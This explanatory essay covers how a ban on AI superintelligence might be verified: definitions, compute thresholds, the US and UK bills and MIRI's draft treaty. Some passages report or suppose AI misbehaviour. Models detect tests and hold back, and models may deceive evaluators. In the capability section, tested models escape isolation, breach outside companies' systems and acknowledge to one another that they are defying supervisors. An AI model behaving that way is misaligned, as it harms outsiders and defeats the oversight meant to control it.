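# Monitoring and Auditing AI Research to Prevent Superintelligence: The Proposed Mechanisms

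## What does it mean to verify that nobody is building superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they want to build it, while a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to forbid it. Such a ban is difficult in practice because each party has to know whether the others are complying. Verification means gathering evidence that gives one party justified confidence about the others' compliance. Arms-control inspectors have long done this for missiles and chemical plants. For AI, most of the tools exist only as proposals, some of which could be used almost immediately, while others are years from working.

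The campaign for a ban on superintelligence took its present form on 22 October 2025, when a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories ranged from Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to the broadcaster Steve Bannon. The one-sentence statement, which had 71,390 signatories by late July 2026, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It includes no method for checking compliance. In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* added a demand for independent overseers with the authority to prohibit highly autonomous systems. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in the US Congress that provide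 for a federal agency to monitor frontier systems, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Both bills were still in committee when The Standard published *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* that November.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence has no agreed definition, and small differences in wording matter once somebody has to enforce one. The signatories of the 2025 statement meant AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, uses "most" instead. A system that beat every living person at mathematics, programming and law but was very bad at everyday planning might well meet the second definition but not the first.

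A US government document about "Super Intelligence" may concern only ordinary AI, such as a spam filter. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term for now means exactly what the old one did.

Frontier AI is a looser term for the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model can stop being frontier AI without changing, because more capable systems appear.

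Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Much of the work on how to verify a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification points out that most chips used to run AI can also train it. Inspectors therefore can't confirm an owner's claim to be doing only inference just by looking at the building, which would look much the same if the chips were training a model.

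Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It is commonly measured in two ways, as the total amount of calculation done and as the capacity of the hardware to do it. The total is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 times 3.1. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. If all eight billion people on Earth did one such operation every second, matching that total would take them about sixteen million years.

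Computing power can be measured in H100-equivalents, much as engine power is measured in horsepower, so that chips of different makes can be compared. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work. H100s cost about $31,000 each in 2025. Laws and treaties can set a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies, in H100-equivalents or in FLOP, the number of operations a training run performs. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would make a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 illegal.

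### Why a cap on compute is not enough

Testing the models themselves is an unreliable way to police a ban. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the scientists' views rather than the UN's, warns that even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's inner workings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that evaluators cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Testing also comes late, because a ban is meant to stop development before a dangerous system exists, and nobody can reliably predict when during development a dangerous ability will appear.

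The proposals mostly focus on the inputs to AI, and Scher counts three main ones: compute, algorithms and data.

Chips are much easier to count than the algorithms and data that also go into AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that chips are physical objects, that many of them sit in data centres that are hard to overlook, and that one Taiwan-based manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Frontier training has also needed more and more chips, as the compute it uses roughly doubled every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. Algorithms and data are information, which a person can carry out on a memory stick or in her head.

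If governments capped every training run at 10^24 FLOP and enforced the cap perfectly, AI capabilities would still rise as researchers found better training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap next year would match one three times that size today. Developers could also improve the training data, for example by writing harder practice problems or having a stronger model write training examples.

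The research behind such gains can require little compute. Scher cites a 2025 estimate by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, of the compute used to develop the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or some 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s cost about a quarter of a million dollars at 2025 prices, and Scher knows of no technique that would reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

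Scher also gives evidence on the other side. Practitioners report that many ideas that work well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to push the frontier eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to notice. Outsiders cannot establish from public information how tightly compute limits research overall, and earlier studies disagree about it. A cap on compute would probably also slow the search for better methods, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

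This is why the more ambitious proposals also cover restricted research, which an agreement or law would forbid because it advances AI towards superintelligence or weakens the checks. Work on splitting one training run among many small sites is an example of the latter, since inspectors look for large ones. Scher deliberately leaves open where the boundary should lie. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but defend it on the grounds that AI progress blocked on one input continues through another. The case is weaker if ideas lead nowhere without very large experiments, because controlling the chips would then stop most progress.

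### Reporting, auditing, monitoring and enforcement

Public discussion often uses the word "oversight" for four different activities. In reporting, the developer tells the authority what it is doing. In an audit, somebody independent of the developer examines its records, systems or conduct. Monitoring is continuous observation, by people or instruments. Enforcement is what happens to the developer after a violation.

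An American nuclear power plant has all four. The operator must report certain faults and events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission sends specialist teams to examine particular systems and the related paperwork. Between these visits, resident inspectors work at the plant full time and observe daily operations; Scher notes that every plant has had them since 1978. If the operator breaks the rules, the commission can fine it or order the reactor to shut down. If any of the four were missing, the others would be much less useful. Inspectors would hardly know where to start without the operator's reports, and without the power to shut down a reactor, the commission could do little to make the operator act on their findings.

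The same division applies to AI. MIRI describes inspectors visiting a data centre to count the chips and look for signs of tampering, much as American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile sites under the START treaties. The visit is an audit, but if the inspectors install cameras before they leave, the cameras are a form of monitoring.

Reporting, auditing and monitoring each have a weakness. A report depends on the honesty of whoever files it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. An audit requires access and some trust, and it shows only the state of things on the day it is done. Monitoring covers the time between audits, but it is intrusive, and the board expects resistance to it because even basic facts, such as a site's location or the number of its chips, may reveal something that a government or company wants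 to keep secret. The board also lists another use for verification, which is to let an honest party show that it is honest without revealing its secrets to a rival.

Unlike the rest, enforcement produces no evidence, but it matters to verification because of what specialists call breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach a dangerous capability after starting to break the rules. Inspectors can report a violation on the first day, but whether that helps depends on how much time is left to act. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft leaves the chips in place for permitted uses, and they acknowledge the objection that a government that openly abandoned the agreement could then move fast, leaving the others little time to respond.

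### Who might break the rules

The amount of evidence needed depends on who the suspected violator is. Scher considers three kinds: a state with a secret programme, an established organisation that the authorities know well, and a rogue academic or small group with few resources.

Established organisations are the most skilled at building AI. His examples include OpenAI and DeepSeek. They have known addresses and generally obey the law, so inspectors can ask for access and expect to get it. The more likely problem with them is that permitted work gradually becomes forbidden work, perhaps without anyone intending it. MIRI says some tools designed for checking rival states would be overkill for domestic companies, which tend to be less adversarial.

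Nearly all of this is reversed for a state. It may be very good at secrecy and may own data centres that outsiders don't know about. The police and courts that would restrain a company answer to the same government that ordered the project. Scher compares such an effort to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb.

The lone academic appears to be the weakest of the three. Scher expects such people to advance slowly, if at all, unless they find an entirely new approach. Scher and colleagues think that approaches outside today's methods would probably need far less compute, so a regime built around chips might miss them. But a lone academic may be easier to detect, because he may be acting from conviction and might publish his work so that the world knows about it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads the open scientific literature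 for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI research.

Criminal penalties would deter many companies and academics, but not a government that has decided to cheat, because it would not face prison. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would drop to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

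### Declared sites and hidden ones

A declared site is a laboratory or data centre that its owner has reported to the verification body, which employs the inspectors. A covert project is prohibited development hidden from that body. Inspecting a declared site is like auditing a registered company, whereas detecting a covert project is like finding a business that never registered.

At a declared site, inspectors know where to go and the owner has a reason to cooperate. But they must still work out whether thousands of chips are being used for permitted activity, without learning more than they need to about code the owner regards as a trade secret. If their method is sound, finding no violation is real evidence about that site. A search for hidden sites has no cooperative owner and no obvious end. If intelligence agencies look for a year and find nothing, there may be no hidden project, or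 it may be well hidden. How far the result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find a project if one existed. Voluntary cooperation does little to remove this uncertainty. Scher and colleagues predict that if countries merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding some back.

Work on one task sometimes helps with the other. A covert team with a small cluster could test new methods in private but would be tempted to use a large, declared data centre for the final training run. Scher therefore wants inspectors to review the code of training runs at declared sites for methods that nobody has published or approved, since an unfamiliar method may come from forbidden research elsewhere. Inspectors cannot catch a project this way if it has enough chips of its own, and Scher regards secret data centres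 as the hardest problem in the field.

For now, such a project would also need skilled people, who might gossip, resign, or go to a journalist. Scher uses an estimate that perhaps tens of thousands of people in the world have the relevant skills. He expects AI systems to take over a growing share of the research, possibly all of it. A covert project could then run on compute alone, with hardly anyone inside who might reveal it.

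## What would the proposed bans forbid?

Inspectors can only check a rule if it defines violations by things they can observe. British law, for example, bars scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. To check this, an inspector needs little more than the date of fertilisation, and doesn't have to judge what the scientists intended or what they might discover. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer cited the rule as a precedent for regulating superintelligence, because Baroness Warnock's committee had proposed it long before scientists could keep embryos growing that long.

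Nobody has found a limit for superintelligence as clear as the 14-day rule for embryo research. A law could define what is forbidden by the developer's purpose, the finished system's capabilities, the amount of compute used in training, or a list of banned kinds of research. The bills introduced in Washington and London in September 2026 combine these tests in different proportions.

### The American and British bills

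Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Some press accounts give an earlier date. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill that day. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders called the legislation "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

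The early announcement is also why accounts of the definition differ. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued with it covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and MeriTalk repeated those words. The bill as introduced is stricter. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes its text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors' 23 September release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, also uses "exceeds" and "most domains". An AI exactly as good as people at everything would meet only the earlier wording. It could still fall under the other half of the definition, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

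Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI systems. Stan reports that the bill defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would have to submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, with a board of scientific advisers, would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

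Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence as an extinction risk, wrote the bill and released it on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It is a private member's bill, which means it lacks government backing. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

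The campaign's draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ in detail from the text that Sobel introduced. Under the draft, the Home Secretary would enforce the law without a new department and could appoint a public authority to do some of the work. Anyone who developed, deployed or operated a superintelligent system could receive a life sentence, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. On conviction, the court would have to confiscate the model's weights, code and hardware, and would normally have to destroy them. The draft also binds the Crown, so government laboratories would not be exempt.

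### Purpose

The most natural way to ban superintelligence is to ban attempts to build it. ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to engage intentionally in activities "designed to develop" superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary industry code would be a defence.

Documents and witnesses would settle a case of this kind. Prosecutors could use business plans, pitches to investors, job advertisements, internal messages, or the testimony of an engineer who had attended the relevant meetings. They would have plenty of evidence today because several companies openly say that superintelligence is their goal, but those companies would presumably stop saying so once a ban took effect. A company could easily rename its "superintelligence team" the "productivity team", and an inspector would still find the same chips running the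 same code in its data centre.

The more serious weakness is that a developer might build superintelligence without aiming to. Suppose a firm wants a better programming assistant, keeps improving it, and ends up with a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. There may be no documents showing a forbidden purpose, because nobody had one.

ControlAI therefore adds an offence of recklessness. A developer would commit it by running a substantial risk of producing superintelligence, or of helping others to produce it, where a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. The draft gives courts two shortcuts that reduce the need to judge the developer's state of mind. Both depend on "precursor skills", the draft's term for abilities whose growth suggests that superintelligence is getting closer. It names four, which count when they are exercised without meaningful human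 direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.

A court would presume that the risk was substantial if the developer's work led to a material improvement in one of these skills. The Home Secretary would also have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering hacking material out of training data and not rewarding a model for manipulative behaviour. If a developer ignored a precaution connected with the risk, that alone would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Inspectors cannot observe recklessness directly, so this rule would give them something they can check, such as whether a company filtered its data.

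### Capability

A capability test is based on what the AI can do, regardless of what its makers intended. The American definition compares the system with people, so an evaluator would need a list of cognitive domains, a rule for how many of them count as "most", and a human score in each. The human score would be hard to set. A system might easily outperform the average adult at chemistry but remain far behind a good chemist, so the result would depend on which of them the law used as the standard.

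ControlAI defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. Its draft covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. ControlAI and Sobel had already proposed a similar definition in an amendment to another bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that amendment covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". An AI that excelled only at mathematics would fall outside both British definitions, though it might count towards the American one. The British approach ties the ban to the harm that its supporters fear, but evaluators cannot test a system by letting it attack the army.

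In practice, the evidence would come from narrower tests of skills such as hacking. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors operate a company's model themselves and order the company not to watch or record the session. The company also could not keep a copy of the questions. This is sensible because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to get them wrong.

Scher warned that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and this is true even of a secret, well-designed test. If a model breaks into a test computer, the evaluator knows that it can do so. But a failure doesn't show that it can't, because she may have worded the task badly or withheld a tool that the model needed, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Somebody might also succeed with the same model next month after giving it a little extra training. To show that a model could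 not do something, she would have to rule out every such possibility, and nobody has a complete list of them.

A ban on superintelligence sets an upper limit on capability, so inspectors using a capability test could sometimes prove that a developer had broken the law, but could not certify that it had complied. The sponsors' summary of 3 September also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. This phrase closes an obvious loophole, but it would make inspection harder, because evaluators would have to consider every easy modification as well as the model itself. The release of 23 September omits the phrase.

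Tests also come late, once the model exists, when testing it can itself be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, according to MeriTalk, OpenAI models undergoing tests broke out of an isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that over a thousand agents took part and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests. None of these systems was a superintelligence, but they breached outsiders' computers during tests meant to find out safely what they could do.

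An earlier American bill, Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, relied on testing of this kind. It would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938* (2025). A developer who deployed such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. This penalty would give a company a strong reason to submit its model before selling it, but would not stop the company from creating the model.

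The Sanders and Casar bill tries to catch the problem earlier through "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that display them, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. An inspector would need to know whether to shut down such a system or only monitor it. If deception were a ground for prohibition, a literal reading would cover many chatbots now on sale, because a user can ask one to write a convincing lie. A narrower reading, limited to models that deceive people on their own initiative, could be hard to enforce because a model good at deceiving people may also be good at deceiving evaluators.

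### Compute

Of the four tests, compute is the most like the embryo rule, because an inspector can check it against a number. The American bill sets its pause at 10^25 operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training altogether.

An H100 chip performs perhaps 4×10^14 useful operations a second during training, so ten thousand of them would need about a month to reach the American threshold. To check a developer's figure, an inspector would multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran, and compare the result with purchase records, electricity bills and the computer's logs. She could also estimate the total before training began, which nobody can do for a model's abilities.

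The threshold measures the size of the training effort rather than the danger of the result, so a very large weather-forecasting model may exceed it while a smaller, more worrying model does not. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time as training methods improve.

It can also be unclear which operations count towards a limit. Suppose one company trains a model with 6×10^24 operations and sells it to another, which trains it further with the same amount. The model's total is then 1.2×10^25, although neither company has reached 10^25. A rule that applied to each training run would not cover this model, while a rule that applied to a system's total training would, if the buyer knew the model's history. Developers can also use a large model to write training examples for a small one, and someone would have to decide whether the large model's computation counted towards the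 small one's total.

ControlAI's draft sets no compute threshold and instead treats compute as something to monitor. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers of computing power, and each would have to keep a register of its customers, how much compute they received and, as far as the supplier knew, what they wanted it for. Any supplier who suspected that a customer was using its chips for a forbidden project would have to report it. An unusually large order would be a reason to investigate, but not an offence. This avoids penalising legitimate heavy users such as weather forecasters, but inspectors would have to assess a project's purpose and capability, which is harder than measuring its compute.

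### Method

A law can also forbid specific kinds of research. Inspectors could then look for violations in code, experiment logs and project plans, without waiting for a dangerous model to appear.

ControlAI's draft would forbid pursuing what it calls precursor accelerants, scientific goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. It names only one, automated AI research and development. The definition covers the aim of having AI systems carry out AI research to a substantial extent, from choosing hypotheses and designing experiments to training other models and designing chips. Anyone who intentionally pursued that aim would face the same penalties as someone who built a superintelligence, including a life sentence.

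Much of what the draft forbids depends on whether an AI system is acting autonomously, meaning that it materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore stay within the law by having an employee approve each stage in advance. This requirement is a real restriction if she reads the plans and sometimes rejects them, but not if she clicks "approve" two hundred times a day. Inspectors would find a complete set of approvals in both cases. The draft's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research has no such exclusion.

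A list of banned methods can cover both too much and too little. Engineers have long used software to search for good training settings, and chip designers use AI to lay out circuits. Some of that work could fall within the definition if nobody approved the choices in advance. An entirely new approach to AI, however, would not be on the list. The Home Secretary could add it, but both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the addition, and by then the approach might be widely known. Adding it might even spread the idea, since people could see from the public list which methods the government considered most promising.

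### Three invented projects

Three hypothetical projects show how much the tests can differ. In the first, a university laboratory uses 5×10^23 FLOP to train a model that designs proteins. In the second, a small company tries a new training method on eight chips and finds that it halves the compute needed for language models. In the third, safety researchers investigate why a model misleads its users, trace the problem to certain training examples, and remove them. The model becomes more honest, but it also learns faster.

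| Project | Purpose | Capability | Compute | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Allowed | Allowed, unless it helps to design weapons | Allowed | Allowed |
| New training method | Depends on the company's documents | No significant model to test | Allowed | Forbidden only if the list covers training efficiency |
| Safety study | Allowed | Little change to measure | Allowed | Depends on whether the list goes by topic or by effect |

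The protein model is by far the largest of the three. A thousand H100s would take about two weeks to train it, but it uses only a twentieth of the compute at which the American pause begins and half of what MIRI's draft would permit. Inspectors could learn its purpose from grant applications and training data, and it outperforms people in one domain rather than most. But a model that can design a useful protein may also be able to design a toxin. If so, it might display one of the American precursor characteristics, even though nobody would call it a superintelligence. ControlAI's draft would probably not cover it as long as a scientist was directing the work, since that draft covers precursor skills only when a system exercises them independently. Inspectors would need a biologist to test what the model could design, because they could not judge that from the size of the training run.

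The training method advances AI more than any of the other projects, but most of the tests do not cover it. The experiment takes a week on eight H100s, or about 2×10^21 FLOP, which is a five-thousandth of the American threshold. It produces no impressive model to evaluate, and the purpose test does not cover it either if the company only wanted to save electricity. Yet once the method is known, every developer can get twice as much out of the same chips. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as estimated, that doubling equals seven or eight months of ordinary progress.

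A list of methods would work here if it covered ways of training models more efficiently. ControlAI's list does not cover them if people, rather than AI systems, did the research. The company might still be prosecuted under the recklessness offence. If another developer used the method to build a model that was much better at hacking, a prosecutor could argue that the original experiment was "materially connected" with the improvement. The court would then presume a substantial risk, but the prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable person would have stopped. A rule based only on what the experimenters built would never apply to the company, though it seems odd for the legality of an experiment to depend on what a stranger later does with it.

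For the safety study, the outcome depends almost entirely on the wording of the list. If it forbids "research on training efficiency", the researchers can reply that they were studying honesty, but if it forbids any research that makes training more efficient, they have broken the law without being able to foresee it. The records would show when they noticed the improvement and what they did next. Stopping to report it would look very different from running ten more experiments to see how much faster the model could learn.

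### Can a law separate safety research from the rest?

Critics of research bans can point out that the safety study is a realistic example. To make a model behave well, researchers have to understand how it learns, and the same understanding helps to make it more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop the technique to get AI systems to follow human wishes, and it became a standard step in turning language models into commercial chatbots. A ban strict enough to stop such methods would also stop much of the work on making AI safer. If the law exempted safety research, laboratories would have a strong incentive to describe their projects as safety research.

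ControlAI's draft accepts the first of these drawbacks, at least for work meant to make superintelligence manageable. In deciding whether a developer was reckless, a court must consider any extra precautions the developer took, except those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one. This reflects the view that if nobody builds a superintelligence, nobody needs to know how to control it. The argument is strong as long as the ban holds. If the ban fails, or a country outside it goes ahead, people may badly need the research they had forbidden.

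A more accommodating answer is to allow safety studies and control their results. The draft partly provides for this by requiring the government to set up a scheme under which people could report accidental results without fear of prosecution, provided they had taken the prescribed measures to avoid them. The researchers in the hypothetical safety study could use it to hand over their faster training method instead of publishing it. They might not, because researchers build careers by publishing, and a discovery that halves a company's computing bill is worth a great deal of money. The scheme also relies on the researchers recognising what they have found.

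The American bill would leave more to the regulator's judgment. Firms would submit plans before developing an advanced system, so the department could ask its scientific advisers how much a borderline project is likely to contribute to safety and how much to capability, which a fixed list cannot assess. The advisers may disagree, and they will be slow if the department has few of them. This approach also would not help with the small experiments that cause most of the difficulty if the duty to submit plans applies only to systems above the 10^25 threshold.

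The overlap is greater in some areas than in others, which may offer a partial solution. Testing whether a finished model lies usually does little to speed up work on the next one, while changing how a model is trained can speed it up a lot. A law could leave researchers free to examine existing models and require approval only for experiments on training methods. An inspector could tell fairly easily from the code and logs whether a team had trained anything. Some findings from examining models would still help developers build new ones. For instance, a team may notice that half of a model does nothing useful, and others could then build a cheaper one.

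An unclear boundary does more harm when the penalties are severe. To use the defence in ControlAI's draft, an individual must show that he did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that he was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but a researcher facing a possible life sentence may not find that very reassuring. The most cautious people would probably leave the field first, and many of them work on safety.

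## Which international regimes have been proposed?

A national ban on superintelligence doesn't bind developers in other countries. Based on the state of the race in 2025, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but left all others unrestricted, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The more detailed proposals are therefore for a treaty.

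In 2023, Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil published an early model treaty. It would have banned AI development above an agreed amount of compute, but it left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. MIRI's November 2025 draft is much more specific. It has fifteen articles, many of them about verifying compliance, and a commentary that explains the choices and lists arms control precedents.

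The draft defines superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore do not have to judge purpose or capability, but the rule is somewhat unfair to developers, because a firm that exceeded the limits to improve its translation software would be treated like one trying to build superintelligence.

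### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would hold nearly all the power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later and could act only when all its members agreed. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and decide which research to restrict. In an emergency, its Director-General could change the training limits or the rules on research immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

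Washington and Beijing would each run their own verification programme, using their own intelligence services, so neither would have to rely on the technical body. The body would have to give both governments everything it received, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues think both would insist on doing their own analysis.

Other countries would have much less say. They could request inspections, propose amendments, and join the Council's debates if invited, but they could not vote. Joining would give them access to the technology, because only members could own or make AI chips in quantity. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the advanced chips but its statehood is disputed. The paper suggests copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear reactors. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the reactors under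 a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Permission to train

The draft would let developers carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone and would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. For anything in between, the developer would first have to submit all the code and training data, along with an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it saw something worrying.

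The hypothetical protein model, at 5×10^23 FLOP, would fall into this middle band. A university in Canada would have to show its code and data to officials of two foreign governments before it could start. That is a heavy burden for a project that few people consider dangerous. The draft therefore lets the technical body make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The body could presume approval for such runs or even allow them to exceed 10^24 FLOP.

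By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They had published the weights of many of them, and weights that thousands of people have downloaded can't be recalled. The draft therefore lets people keep using these existing models but forbids training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They use compute only as a stand-in for ability. Because nobody knows the scale at which models become dangerous, they set the compute ceiling slightly below the level of the strong models of August 2025.

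### Why sixteen chips?

The draft requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to monitoring, so that somebody would notice a training run that exceeded the limit. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but many small clusters would have to move into larger data centres.

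The number 16 makes more sense next to the training limits. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the format in which the draft rates chips. Suppose the owner of 16 of them gets half of that speed in practice:

- 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8×10^15 FLOP per second
- 10^22 ÷ (8×10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks
- 10^24 ÷ (8×10^15) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

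Scher and colleagues get half these times, about a week and two years, because they assume the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so the faster run would use up its allowance sooner.

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could cross the lower line in a week or two without permission. This would break the rules, but Scher and colleagues are not very worried, because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. To cross the upper line, the same person would have to run the chips for two to four years. If the draft allowed 160 unmonitored chips, that would take between ten weeks and five months, and with 1,600 chips it would take a week or two. The ban on large training runs would then depend on the honesty of anyone who could afford a medium-sized cluster.

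A much lower chip limit would make the training ban safer but would be very hard to enforce, because the authors already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. They chose 16 chips as a compromise and say the limit may have to fall to 8.

An owner might try to avoid the rule by splitting a cluster, but the draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, are linked by a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same task over any network. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. So would 32 chips in two garages training one model over an ordinary internet connection, though an inspector would have much more trouble noticing them.

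The calculation also assumes that training methods stay the same. If they keep improving at the estimated threefold a year, a developer who waited a year could match the four-year run in sixteen months, and would finish well before a rival who started immediately. The draft therefore has to slow research as well to keep the chip limit meaningful.

### Restricting research

The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

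- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training a model across scattered sites or for evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled activities could continue under supervision. Members would also have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work.

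These rules are the only part of the draft that would apply to the small company whose experiment on eight chips halves the compute needed for training, because its cluster and training run are too small to be declared or reported. Even these rules might not apply, because the draft refers to methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute required, and the technical body would have to decide whether halving it is enough. Each country would set up a secure system for researchers to report accidental discoveries. Checks would rely on interviews, employment records and auditors stationed in high-risk organisations.

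### Inspections on suspicion

A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a location the host has not chosen. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and each country would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year.

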